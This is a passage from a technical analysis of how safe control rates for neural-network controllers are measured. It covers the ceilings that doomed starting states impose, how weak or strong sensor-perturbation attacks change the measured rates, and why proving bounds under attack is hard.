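So far the calculation has ignored the term 0.5z², which makes matters worse. It pushes x toward the upper limit whenever z is different from zero, so braking itself has a cost. If y falls at rate r, lowering it by a small amount dy takes a time dy/r, and over that time x rises by

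(y + 0.5r²) dy/r = (y/r + r/2) dy.

Gentle braking takes too long, and hard braking makes the second part large. The best rate is r = √(2y), which makes the bracket equal √(2y). Adding this up as y falls from y₀ to zero gives a minimum rise in x of (2√2/3) y₀^1.5. Averaging over the box then gives a doomed share of 1/15, or 6.7%, even if z and u have no limits. If z is limited to 0.5, the best rate cannot be reached when y is above 0.125, and the share rises to 7.0%.

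Starts near the opposite limit, x = −0.5, can also be impossible to keep safe if y is strongly negative. The 0.5z² term helps the controller there, and such starts make up only about 1.8% of the box. The two sides together account for 8.8%, so the highest achievable safe control rate is about 91%. Starts that leave through the limits on y lower it by nearly another percentage point.

| Controller for the third system | Published rate without perturbations | Failures in 500 |
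|---|---|---|
| Network expert | 91% | 45 |
| Polynomial expert | 88.6% | 57 |
| Switching between the experts | 96.8% | 16 |
| Mixture | 98.2% | 9 |
| Plain student | 97.6% | 12 |
| Robust student | 99% | 5 |

A sample of 500 should contain about 44 doomed starts. The two experts' rates are consistent with that, but the other four are not. Sampling luck can't explain the gap, because even at the lowest estimate, with 4.5% of starts doomed, the chance of five or fewer failures is about one in 100,000.

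The stated set-up and the published rates therefore can't both be right, but it is unclear which is wrong. The simulation may have used a wider safe region, a smaller initial set or slightly different equations. Failing to check the limit on z would not explain the mismatch, because the 6.7% doesn't depend on that limit and would still put the ceiling at about 93%.

An earlier paper makes a wider safe region plausible. *Stabilization of polynomial dynamical systems using linear programming based on Bernstein polynomials* (Ben Sassi and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) studies the same equations with the same limits on the control input, but in a box where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. If the 2021 simulation counted a run as safe within that larger box and drew its starts from the smaller one, no start would be certain to leave the safe region, and a result of 99% would be possible. Nothing in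 *Cocktail* confirms that the simulation was set up this way.

Similarly, in the earlier paper, Ben Sassi and Sankaranarayanan list the larger box as invariant under the controller they found. But at x = 1, y = 0.5 and z = 0, x is rising at a rate of 0.5. The control input does not appear in the equation for x′, so no controller can stop the system from leaving the box at that point. This oversight is easy to repeat when using one box as both the safe region and the initial set.

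No correction has turned up. The conference version by Wang and colleagues gives the same box and the same rates as the preprint. Neither the University of Liverpool's record of the manuscript nor the website of Wang, the lead author, mentions a correction. The website also lists no code for the experiments. Code may exist elsewhere, and checking the limits on x in that code would probably settle the matter quickly.

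The mismatch affects the level of the rates more than the comparison between the students. If all controllers faced the same test, the students can still be compared. Under attack, the plain student failed from 42 starts and the robust student from nine. But the rates can't serve as a benchmark, because no controller can reach them on the system as described.

### One method, 100% and 88.4%

The 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of starting states alone can affect the results. Its method switches between two existing controllers, and a guard rule allows it to use a controller only while the state is inside that controller's invariant set. All the starting states came from inside these sets.

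On the oscillator, the switching method was safe from 100% of the starting points, compared with 86.4% and 95.6% for the two controllers on their own and 92% for switching between them at random. The second system was a car that follows another at a distance of 120 to 180, with its speed between 25 and 55. The switching method was again safe from 100% of starting points, compared with 97.4% for a conventional controller, 99% for a neural network and 99.6% for random switching.

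The 100% figures follow from the guard rule and the choice of starting states, provided the invariant sets are correct, so the simulation could only have exposed a mistake in the computation. The results without the guard are more informative. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the switching program had learned to avoid unsafe choices so well that it stayed safe in more than 99.6% of the oscillator runs and all the car runs. It also remained at 100% when they doubled the disturbance to a level the proof didn't cover.

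The energy figures again distinguish controllers that the safe control rate does not. On the oscillator, random switching was safer than the first controller but used about three times as much energy (383.8 against 130.1), while learned switching used 127.8. On the car, random switching had a higher safe control rate than either of its two component controllers but used the most energy, 1,085.5 against 835.7 for learned switching.

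A year later, *Cocktail* used the same switching method as a baseline and reported a safe control rate of 88.4% on the same oscillator. The starts now came from the whole square, including points outside the invariant sets, where the guarantee does not hold. The runs were also half as long, which should have made the test easier, and the two experts may have been different networks. The 11.6-point drop from 100% therefore does not isolate the effect of the starts, but the corners where runs are bound to fail explain only about 1.4 points of it.

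An oscillator that starts outside the invariant sets can sometimes still be kept safe. Wang and colleagues tried a start at a corner of the square where position and velocity have opposite signs, so the oscillator is moving inward. It became unsafe after one step under the first controller and after a few steps under the second. A switching program trained on the whole square brought it back into the invariant sets, where one of the controllers could keep it safe from then on. A test that draws its starts only from those sets would not reveal this difference between the switching program and the individual controllers.

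### Making the rate say more about the controller

One way to correct for a ceiling is to divide the safe initial set by only the part of the initial set from which some controller could keep the system safe, rather than by the whole set. A score of 100% then means that the controller kept the system safe from every starting point where that was possible. For the oscillator, this means dividing the published rates by 0.986. The plain student's rate under attack becomes 96.6%, and the robust student's becomes 100.2%, which is 100% within sampling error. For the third system, the robust student's 99% would have become nearly 109%, which would have exposed the mismatch before publication.

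The new denominator is hard to calculate because it depends on what the best possible controller could do. Arguments like the stopping distance identify only some of the starts from which no controller can stay safe. Any they miss remain in the denominator, so the corrected rate still understates how good the controller is. In two or three dimensions, a computer can check a fine grid of states and find nearly all the unsafe starts, but each further coordinate multiplies the size of the grid.

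Attacks complicate the correction further, because they can make it impossible to save starts that any good controller would save with correct readings. For example, no start is doomed for the cart on the four-place track when readings are correct. With errors of up to 2, however, a reading of 3 can come from a cart at 1, which has to move right, or from a cart at 4, which has to move left. Whatever the controller does at that reading, an attacker can make the cart fall from one of the two ends. The one-step worst-case rate can therefore be at most 75%. The controller described earlier scored 50%, while one that always moves the cart right would score 75%. The second controller is better under attack over one step, but over more steps it would drive the cart off the right end from every start.

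The other remedy is to test starts where the outcome is in doubt. Sun and colleagues did this for their unsafe ratio by using critical starts, from which the system soon fails if the control input is zero. Used alone, this makes the ceiling problem worse. Zero input can't save a start that no input can save, so every doomed start in the oscillator's square would count as critical. If the critical starts filled a quarter of the square, an area of 4, the doomed area of 0.22 would make up 5.5% of the test instead of 1.4%, and the best possible score would fall to 94.5%. The two remedies work best together, with controllers compared only on starts that need a controller and that some controller can save. Like the unsafe ratio, though, the result would not show how often the system fails from ordinary starts.

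## How does the choice of attack change the result?

Testing a starting state takes one simulation when there is no attacker. To test it under attack, the tester also has to search for the sensor errors that do the most harm from that start, so the measured safe control rate depends on how well the search finds them.

A test cannot try every possible attack. For the oscillator in *Cocktail*, an attacker picks two errors at each of 100 steps, or 200 numbers per run. Even if each error could only take its largest positive or negative value, there would be 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁶⁰. In practice, a test uses a rule that produces one sequence, or a few, for each starting state.

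### Why a weak attack makes a controller look safer

If a simulated attack drives the system out of the safe region, the start is certainly unsafe in the worst case. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Proofs err in the opposite direction, because a start may be safe even though nobody has managed to prove it. Apart from sampling error, therefore,

certified rate ≤ worst-case rate ≤ attacked rate.

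Testing more starts does not bring the attacked rate closer to the worst-case rate. For the cart on the four-place track, with reading errors of up to 2, the attack that always adds 2 leaves half the starts safe over two steps. A test of this attack on a million random starts would give a rate very close to 50%, even though the worst-case rate is zero.

A poor attack can do less harm than random noise. Suppose the attacker always adds 1 to the reading. A cart at 1 then gets the reading 2 and moves right, and a cart at 2 gets the reading 3 and moves left, so the cart alternates between 1 and 2 forever. Carts that start at 3 or 4 soon join this pattern. The attacked rate is therefore 100% over any horizon, while random noise within the same bound lowers the rate to 86% after two steps and 28% after twenty.

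Using several attacks estimates the worst-case rate better than using one, provided the tester combines the results for each start. Always subtracting 2 also leaves half the starts safe over two steps, but it is the other half. The lower of the two rates is still 50%. Counting a start as safe only if it stays safe under both attacks gives zero, which is the correct worst-case rate.

The comparison should also include a run without any attack, because an error of zero is always within the bound. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained 500 controllers to cross a small grid while allowing for false position readings. They scored each controller by its worst average result, whether against one of 21 learned attackers or with no attack. For 268 of the 500, the unattacked run alone gave the worst score.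 These controllers' precautions against false readings often made them wander until time ran out, even when every reading was correct.

### Gradient attacks

The gradient formula that *Cocktail* used in robust distillation and in its test attack is known as the *fast gradient sign method*. Researchers first developed it against image classifiers. It relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss ℓ. For a small error d in a reading with n coordinates,

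ℓ(s + d) ≈ ℓ(s) + d₁ ∂ℓ/∂s₁ + … + dₙ ∂ℓ/∂sₙ.

If no coordinate of d may exceed the perturbation bound Δ, the right-hand side is largest when every coordinate has its full size and the same sign as its derivative:

d = Δ · sign(∇ₛ ℓ).

The method is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation per time step. It is exact if ℓ is a linear function of the reading, but a neural network can be quite nonlinear within the bound. A common refinement takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient and cutting the total error back to the bound after each one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 25 steps, each 5% of the bound.

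Both versions fail if the gradient is uninformative. For example, a controller that rounds its command to a few fixed levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the formula gives d = 0 and the attacked rate equals the rate without perturbations, however fragile the controller is.

A more basic limitation is that the loss in *Cocktail* measures the error in a single command, and a large error is not necessarily dangerous. For example, with the oscillator at (−1.5, 1.9), the hand-written rule u = −10s₁ − 8s₂ and errors of up to 0.2 in each reading, an attacker can change the command by at most 3.6. Lowering both readings by 0.2 raises the command by 3.6 and sends the oscillator out of the square, as before. Raising both readings by 0.2 lowers the command by 3.6, so the controller brakes harder and the velocity drops to a safe 1.67. An attacker who considers only the size of the command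 error has no reason to prefer the first option.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured both weaknesses in another test, where a controller steers a point through a square with sides of length 5. Position errors could be as large as 0.25. A ten-step gradient attack changed the controller's action in 28% of the states visited, but lowered the average return only from 4.08 to 4.06. In the states where a simple grid search could find an error that changed the action, the gradient attack found one only 47% of the time. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with the same error bound, lowered the average return to −18.12.

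### Testing with the attack used in training

*Cocktail* used the same formula for training and testing, so the robust student's good results under attack show that it learned to handle this kind of error. They don't establish how well it would handle a different attack within the same bound.

Fan and colleagues found that controllers trained to withstand disturbed readings can commit few safety violations under random errors but many under a deliberate attack. They attacked controllers that other researchers had trained this way and counted the violations in each run. Their attack uses a model of the system to predict the next state and picks the error that makes this state look most dangerous. In a task where a car drives in a circle, an undefended controller averaged 48 violations under random errors and 96.8 under this attack. Three controllers trained on disturbed readings averaged between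 0.1 and 15 under random errors, but between 65 and 72 under the attack. In one of the drone tasks, the same three kinds of training increased violations under attack, with averages of 108 to 259 compared with 65.6 for the undefended controller.

Another kind of defense worked better. It penalizes the controller during training if a slight change in its input changes its output a lot. The best version cut the car's average under attack from 96.8 to 0.8. In one drone task, though, a defense of this kind roughly halved the reward the controller earned in normal operation.

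*Cocktail*'s robust distillation combines both ideas, so part of its benefit should carry over to other attacks. If the published Lipschitz constants are valid bounds for Euclidean distance, errors of up to 0.2 in each coordinate can change the robust student's command on the oscillator by at most 2.1, and the plain student's by at most 5.8. These limits hold for every attack within that error range, but they can't be used to determine how many starting states would remain safe under the strongest one.

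### Attackers that learn to plan

An attacker who wants the system to fail at some point has to plan ahead, because perturbations compound along a trajectory (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Once the controller k is fixed, planning the attack is a control problem in which the controller is part of the system the attacker steers. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and picks an error d, and the system moves to f(s, k(s + d)).

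Let Vₙ(s) be 1 if the attacker can force a failure from s within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Outside the safe region V is always 1, and inside it V₀ is 0. For larger n,

Vₙ(s) = max over allowed d of Vₙ₋₁(f(s, k(s + d))).

The worst-case rate over T steps is the share of the initial set where V_T = 0. On the track, V₁ is 1 at positions 1 and 4, and V₂ is 1 everywhere, so the worst-case rate is again 50% over one step and zero over two. For each step, the calculation checks five errors at each of four positions. That makes 2,000 cases for 100 steps, compared with 5¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of errors.

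With continuous states, the table of values becomes a grid, which soon gets too large as the number of coordinates grows. Reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that learns from simulated attacks. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formulated the problem of attacked observations as a decision process. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), that work offered no practical way to build an attacker that takes long-term rewards into account, so its defenses proved too weak against stronger attacks. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the controller lost reward.

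Nakanishi and colleagues show how much such attackers can change an evaluation. They tested two controllers for a simulated two-legged walker, one trained with a penalty on output changes and the other trained against a learned attacker. All tests used the same bound and 20 runs per attack. The last two attackers in the table have the same design but were trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

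| Attack on the walker's readings | Average return, penalty on output changes | Average return, trained against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,323 | 3,948 |
| Random errors | 4,320 | 3,977 |
| Largest change in the action | 4,305 | 4,003 |
| Gradient attack on predicted reward | 4,162 | 3,813 |
| Learned attacker, PPO | 4,101 | 3,416 |
| Learned attacker, SAC | 293 | 2,359 |

The first controller looks almost immune in every row but the last, which shows the strongest attacker. It also has the higher return in those rows, so anyone testing without that attacker would have wrongly judged it the more robust of the two.

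These results are returns, but their spread gives a rough idea of the safe control rate. Under one learned attacker, the first controller's mean return of 4,101 has a standard deviation of only 19, so probably no run ended in a fall. Under the other, its mean return of 293 has a standard deviation of 900, which fits 20 runs in which one went almost normally and 19 ended nearly at once. If a fall counts as leaving the safe region, the safe control rate would be about 100% under one attacker and 5% under the other.

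*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for a walker controller with no special defense. Its average return was 4,662 without an attack, 4,628 with random errors and 4,507 under an attack that maximized the change in its actions. Two learned attackers reduced it to 719 and 336. In the same tests, an attack aimed at the critic, the network that predicts future reward, raised the average return of a one-legged hopping robot from 2,101 to 3,156.

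An attack can be strong without learning from long simulations if it has a good measure of long-term harm. In the test where a point moves through a square, Venkatesh and colleagues also tried a simple search. At each step, it compared 32 possible readings and chose the one that led the controller to the action with the lowest future reward, according to the controller's own estimates for the true state. This lowered the average return to −20.75, slightly below the learned attacker's −18.12.

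Fan and colleagues found comparable evidence with a real robot, a small car that uses a camera to drive around an indoor track. They added errors to the compressed image data and speed measurements that the controller receives. Every run started from the same place and lasted up to 300 steps.

| Errors added to the robot's input | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random | 0 of 5 |
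| Chosen to change the action most | 10 of 25 |
| Chosen to make the next state dangerous | 17 of 19 |

Neither attacker in the last two rows had access to the controller, so both used a stand-in trained on recordings of safe driving. Since they had the same information, the difference between 10 of 25 and 17 of 19 comes from what each tried to achieve. Five random runs are too few to rule out even a failure rate of 40%, but a further test with twice the bound gave a similar result. The car left the track in none of nine runs with random errors and in all nine under an attack with access to the controller. The starting place was fixed, so these figures apply to one start rather than to a share of an initial set.

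### When a learned attacker fails to learn

Training an attacker can also fail, which can make the controller look more robust than it is. Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers against a cautious cart-pole controller. The pole stayed up for so long that, for four of the five trained controllers, the attacker never caused a failure during its training and so had nothing to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues did not count those results as evidence of robustness.

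The fifth controller scored the maximum of 500 against an attacker trained in the ordinary way, but only 100 against a second attacker that was rewarded for every bit of tilt and drift from the center. A high score can therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust controller. The safe control rate is prone to this problem because the obvious reward for an attacker is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. An attacker that starts out unable to cause a failure gets no information about how to improve.

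An attacker may also lack information that it needs. Some of the grid controllers keep track of which true positions are consistent with their past readings, so an attacker can't predict what they will do next from the true position alone. It also needs to see the controller's memory. When Venkatesh and colleagues gave their attackers access to this memory, the average return of one type of controller fell from −159 to −435. The controllers in *Cocktail* react only to the current reading, so an attacker needs to see only the true state.

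A quick check can reveal a failed search. A larger perturbation bound still allows every smaller error, so the worst-case safe control rate can never rise as the bound grows. If the measured rate under attack rises by more than sampling error, the attack at the larger bound must have missed errors that worked at the smaller one. This check doesn't work for a total count of violations. In one of Fan and colleagues' drone tasks, the total fell under stronger attacks even though violations per step kept rising, because the share of flights that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

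### Errors that arrive at the right moment

Timing alone can separate a harmless sequence of errors from a disastrous one. Let x be a system's distance from its target, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The ideal command would be −x. Suppose the controller overcorrects and uses −1.99 times its reading. Each step then carries the system past the target to the other side, only 1% closer than before. With a reading error d, the next state is −0.99x − 1.99d. Writing w for −1.99d gives

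x(t+1) = −0.99 x(t) + w(t),

where reading errors of up to about 0.5 keep w between −1 and 1.

If w is random and uniform over that range, its variance is 1/3. The long-run variance v of x satisfies v = 0.99²v + 1/3, so v is about 16.75 and the standard deviation is about 4.1. A constant error of the largest size does even less harm, because x settles near 0.5.

Now let the attacker choose the signs. Starting from zero,

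x(T) = w(T−1) − 0.99 w(T−2) + 0.99² w(T−3) − …

If w alternates between 1 and −1, all the terms have the same sign, and their sizes add up to 100(1 − 0.99ᵀ). The distance from the target reaches 63 after 100 steps and 99 after 500, and it approaches 100 as the attack continues. Each push comes as the system is moving in the same direction, like a well-timed push on a child's swing.

Suppose the safe region runs from −50 to 50 and the starts lie between −1 and 1. Over 100 steps, the chance that random errors cause a failure is less than one in a hundred million, so no realistic number of random rollouts would find one. Yet an attacker can make every start fail, so the worst-case safe control rate is zero. With a horizon of 50 steps, even the best attack can push the state only to about 40, so the worst-case rate is 100%.

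In this one-dimensional system an attacker doesn't need to plan, because pushing x as far out as possible at each step produces the alternating sequence. This simple attack works less well on a cart-pole. A false reading changes the force on the cart, which changes how fast the pole rotates, but the pole's angle changes only one step later. An attacker who looked just one step ahead at the angle would conclude that no false reading had any effect.

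*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) tested this case with a neural network controller and a simplified, linear model of the cart-pole. Only the reading of the pole's angle contained errors. The paper used a linear approximation of the network to calculate how much an error at one moment would move the pole at each later moment. Let Φ(j) be the effect of an error after j steps. To push the pole as far as possible at time T, the attacker gives the error at time t its full size and the sign of Φ(T−t). In the simple system above, Φ changes sign at every step, so the sign of the best attack alternates.

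Errors and pole angles are given here in units of 0.014 degrees. With random errors of up to 5 units, the pole's largest deviation in a million steps was 5.2 units, and the standard deviation was 1.1. A designed sequence of 2,500 errors within the same bound excited a resonance of the cart-pole and its controller, producing a deviation of 31.4 units, more than 28 standard deviations from zero. An even worse sequence may exist, because the calculation used to design this one ignored the nonlinear part of the network's response.

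The million random steps were a reasonable test of random noise, but they were misleading as evidence about an attacker. Both deviations are tiny, 0.07 and 0.44 degrees, so this cart-pole would pass either test under the limit of about 12 degrees that *Cocktail* uses. The choice of test would change the verdict only if the limit were between 0.07 and 0.44 degrees (5.2 and 31.4 units).

For very small errors, of up to one unit, the 2019 experiment also found the exact worst case, because the deviation that the designed attack reached matched the limit that Wang, Weng and Daniel could prove. For larger errors, the deviation the attack reached was below the proven limit, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

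A short run can miss this kind of resonance. The designed sequence lasted 50 seconds of simulated time, but the cartpole runs in *Cocktail* lasted 4 seconds, so even a perfect attacker might not have had time to build up a dangerous swing.

### The smallest error that causes a failure

The safe control rate is the share of starting states from which the system stays safe when errors are limited to a fixed size. For a single starting state s₀, we can instead find m(s₀), the smallest perturbation bound at which some sequence of errors makes the system fail within T steps. The worst-case rate at a bound Δ is then the share of starting states with m(s₀) greater than Δ. Knowing m for every starting state would give the worst-case rate at every bound, whereas an ordinary test gives an estimate for only one bound.

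Over two steps on the track, m is 2 for every starting position, so the worst-case rate falls from 100% to zero when the bound rises from 1 to 2. Attacking a cart at 2 requires an error of 1 and then an error of 2, which gives an m of 2 because an attack is measured by its largest error, not the sum.

For a controller that chooses among a few fixed actions, an exact search can find m. It builds a tree whose branches are the possible actions at each step. A neural network verifier calculates the smallest sensor reading error that would make the controller take each branch. The search always extends the path whose largest error so far is smallest, so the first path to reach an unsafe state needs the least noise. If the search stops early, the noise level it has reached is a proven lower limit on m.

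The exact minimum is a benchmark for other attacks. In a cart-pole test over 15 steps, errors of 1.6% of each sensor's range were enough to cause a failure. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65% and succeeded in every trial at 2.5%. Two attacks that used simpler rules to decide when to strike needed at least 13.2% and 14.7% to succeed even once. With a bound of 5%, the controller would have an attacked rate of 100% under either simpler attack and 0% under the learned one.

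The method's main limitation is the size of the tree. With two actions, there are 32,768 possible paths after 15 steps, and each further step doubles that number. A continuous command, like those in *Cocktail*, would first have to be divided into a few levels, which changes the controller under test.

The guarantee also covers only one starting state at a time. Finding the most vulnerable state in a large initial set requires another search, which can miss the worst case just as an attack can. In a test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the search ran backward from possible collisions, and a sampling program chose which collisions to examine. The program returned one that required errors of 0.65% of the sensor range, though another required only 0.63%.

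## Why is it hard to prove a bound when the sensors are under attack?

A proof would avoid the problem of weak attacks, because it covers every sequence of errors within the perturbation bound. In *Cocktail*, Wang and colleagues proved that their final network was safe from some starting states, but only with correct sensor readings. For readings with errors they relied on simulation, explaining that they could not reduce the over-approximation error enough in a reasonable computing time, and that the tools of the time could not analyze some of the controllers in the comparison. For example, the switching method jumps between the two experts' commands, but their verification method requires a command that changes continuously with the state.

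### One pass through a network

Neural networks are hard to verify even before they control anything. In a ReLU network, a very common type, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Verifying the network means determining whether any input from a given set leads to a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in earlier proofs. The result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

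Each neuron can be on (z above zero) or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that formula gives a forbidden output. But 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰ patterns (about 10¹⁵), which is too many to check one by one.

Sälzer and Lange show that no fast method works for every network by translating logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and small groups of neurons act as "and", "or" and "not". Inputs can also take values in between, such as 0.4, so another group of neurons computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The network can produce the forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

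This applies to the hardest networks, and a controller with few inputs can be much easier to check. The oscillator's controller has two inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it divides the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, with a linear formula on each, and a computer can check them all. In general, a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(hd) pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that checking every piece is essentially the best possible general method. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

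### The network in a loop

A controller acts at every step, so its output affects its own next input. If the system's dynamics were linear, 100 steps with a one-layer controller would be equivalent to one pass through a network with 100 hidden layers. For two inputs, the exponent hd would rise from 2 to 200. An attacker who chooses two errors per step adds another 200 inputs, which raises the exponent to about 20,000. These exponents give upper limits on the number of pieces, and real controllers have far fewer, but checking every piece is no longer realistic.

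With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system controlled by a neural network will reach a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, showed this with a network whose three inputs and three outputs represent the current line of a simple computer program and the values of its two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one line, and the system feeds the output back as the next state. Asking whether the loop ever reaches a certain state is then the same as asking whether the program ever stops, which is undecidable in general. The counters can grow without limit, unlike a state confined to a square, but Schilling and Zimmermann cite a similar older result for networks whose neurons output only values between 0 and 1.

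*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) similarly shows that, for linear systems with a ReLU controller, no algorithm can always decide whether the system settles down from every starting state. The literal definition of the safe initial set has no time limit, so no method can determine that set in every case. A fixed horizon such as *Cocktail*'s 100 steps makes the question decidable in principle for a ReLU network and the oscillator's equations, but deciding it can still take far too much computation.

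Tools therefore trade off precision against speed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two groups. Combinatorial methods translate the network and the dynamics into one large search problem, which is precise but slow. Propagation methods work one step at a time, like the box calculation described earlier. They can handle larger systems but lose information at every step.

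### Bounding the controller and the system separately

One number is enough to show how such a calculation can fail. Let

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.6(x(t) + d(t)),

where d(t) is a sensor error between −0.1 and 0.1. Without control, x would grow by 10% per step. With the controller, the two terms combine into

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6d(t).

If x is within 0.12 of zero, the next x is at most 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12 from zero. The system therefore stays within 0.12 forever, whatever the attacker does.

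Suppose a tool bounds the two terms of the original equation separately. The term 1.1x lies between −0.132 and 0.132. The reading lies between −0.22 and 0.22, so the command also lies between −0.132 and 0.132. Adding the two ranges gives a limit of 0.264. To reach it, x would have to be 0.12 while the sensor read −0.22, which an error of at most 0.1 cannot cause. The tool includes this impossible case because it ignores how the command depends on the state. The next step starts from this overly wide range, and each step increases the limit from r to 1.7r + 0.06.

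| Step | True limit on the distance from zero | Limit from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.632 |

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. The calculation allows any command in the range at any state, including commands that push the system the wrong way, so the bounds lose the benefit of feedback. Even with perfect sensors, the separate bounds grow by a factor of 1.7 at each step, although the true distance from zero halves.

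*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure with a real network and a nonlinear system with two state variables. Boxes computed from separate bounds grew until they passed the tool's limit at 25 steps. A method that kept part of the connection proved that the system reached its goal after 35 steps.

Better tools bound the command with formulas that depend on the state. One such method, CROWN, described in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023), bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input that hold over a given box. The controller in the example is linear, so both functions equal −0.6 times the reading. The terms in x then combine correctly, and the tool gives the true limit of 0.12.

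A nonlinear network leaves a gap between the two functions, and the tool has to treat this gap as one more unknown error. The gap usually widens as the box of possible readings grows. Suppose the command can differ from −0.6 times the reading by up to 0.3 times the largest possible reading. If x is within r of zero, the reading is within r + 0.1, and the limit for the next step is

0.5r + 0.06 + 0.3(r + 0.1) = 0.8r + 0.09.

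This settles at 0.45, which is usable but almost four times the limit for the linear controller. With correct readings, the same calculation gives 0.8r, which shrinks to zero. If the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the limit under attack becomes r + 0.11 and grows forever. The attack makes the calculation harder by adding its own error and by widening the range of readings over which the tool has to approximate the network.

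### How errors build up over many steps

Boxes lose further information when there are several state variables. In suitable units, the position and velocity of a frictionless spring move around a circle, so a square of starting states rotates without changing size. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If a tool replaces the square with this box and repeats the process every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide after one full turn, although the true set is back where it started. Smaller steps make the box grow even more. At 0.05 radians per step, it widens by about 5% each time and by a factor of almost 400 over a full turn.

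This is the *wrapping effect*. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) identifies the mismatch between the shapes of the enclosing set and the true set as one source of error, and reduces it with shapes that adapt to the system. Some systems allow the exact shape to be kept, but the computation required grows quickly. In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022), the exact reachable set is a union of many-sided shapes whose number and complexity grow exponentially, so the method has to simplify them.

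Sensor errors also weaken the usual remedy, which is to split the initial set into small cells. With correct readings and no disturbance, the starting state determines the whole trajectory, so a small enough cell keeps the boxes small over a fixed number of steps. But when there is a new error at every step, even a single starting state leads to a spread of states. When the example starts at exactly x = 0, the separate bounds give limits of 0.06, 0.162, 0.335, 0.630 and 1.131 over five steps, while the true distance never reaches 0.12. Splitting the initial set can't tighten these limits, because the set is already a single point.

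Splitting the set again at every step does help. If the tool cuts the range of x into ten equal pieces each time, bounds each piece separately and joins the results, the limit settles at 0.158. This takes ten pieces per step for one variable, but 10,000 for four variables and ten billion for ten variables.

A tool can also keep every error as a separate unknown. After two steps,

x(2) = 0.25x(0) − 0.3d(0) − 0.6d(1),

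and each later step adds another term. A tool that merges the older error terms into a box to save memory brings back some of the wrapping effect.

Tools available at the time could account for sensor errors. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes both measurement noise and disturbances, and splits the initial set to tighten its bounds. But Wang and colleagues reported that they could not get precise enough bounds for their nonlinear systems within a reasonable time.

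### Replacing the network with polynomials

In both their papers, Wang and colleagues avoid analyzing the network directly. They approximate it with a *Bernstein polynomial*, a weighted average of the network's outputs at evenly spaced points. For a controller k with one input between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree m is

B(x) = Σ k(j/m) · C(m, j) · xʲ(1 − x)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, m,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. A bound ε on the approximation error then guarantees that

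B(x) − ε ≤ k(x) ≤ B(x) + ε.

The analysis treats this ε as a disturbance added to the real one. Proving that the polynomial system is safe under the combined disturbance also proves that the original system is safe.

This approximation is poor near a sharp bend. Let k(x) = |x − ½|, which is zero at the midpoint. The polynomial of degree 2 gives 0.25 there, and degree 4 still gives 0.1875. If we cut the interval at the bend, each half of k is a straight line, which a polynomial of degree 1 fits exactly. ReLU networks are made of flat pieces joined at bends, so dividing the states into regions, each with its own polynomial, can reduce the error more than raising the degree.

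In 2020, Wang and colleagues found this with one of their two oscillator controllers. The errors in the table are fractions of the largest control input.

| Approximation | Error bound | Resulting invariant set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 | 0.27 | empty | not reported |
| One polynomial, degree 5 | 0.169 | not reported | not reported |
| One polynomial, degree 7 | 0.163 | much smaller than with three | 41 hours |
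| Three polynomials, degree 3 | 0.102 | largest | 2 hours |

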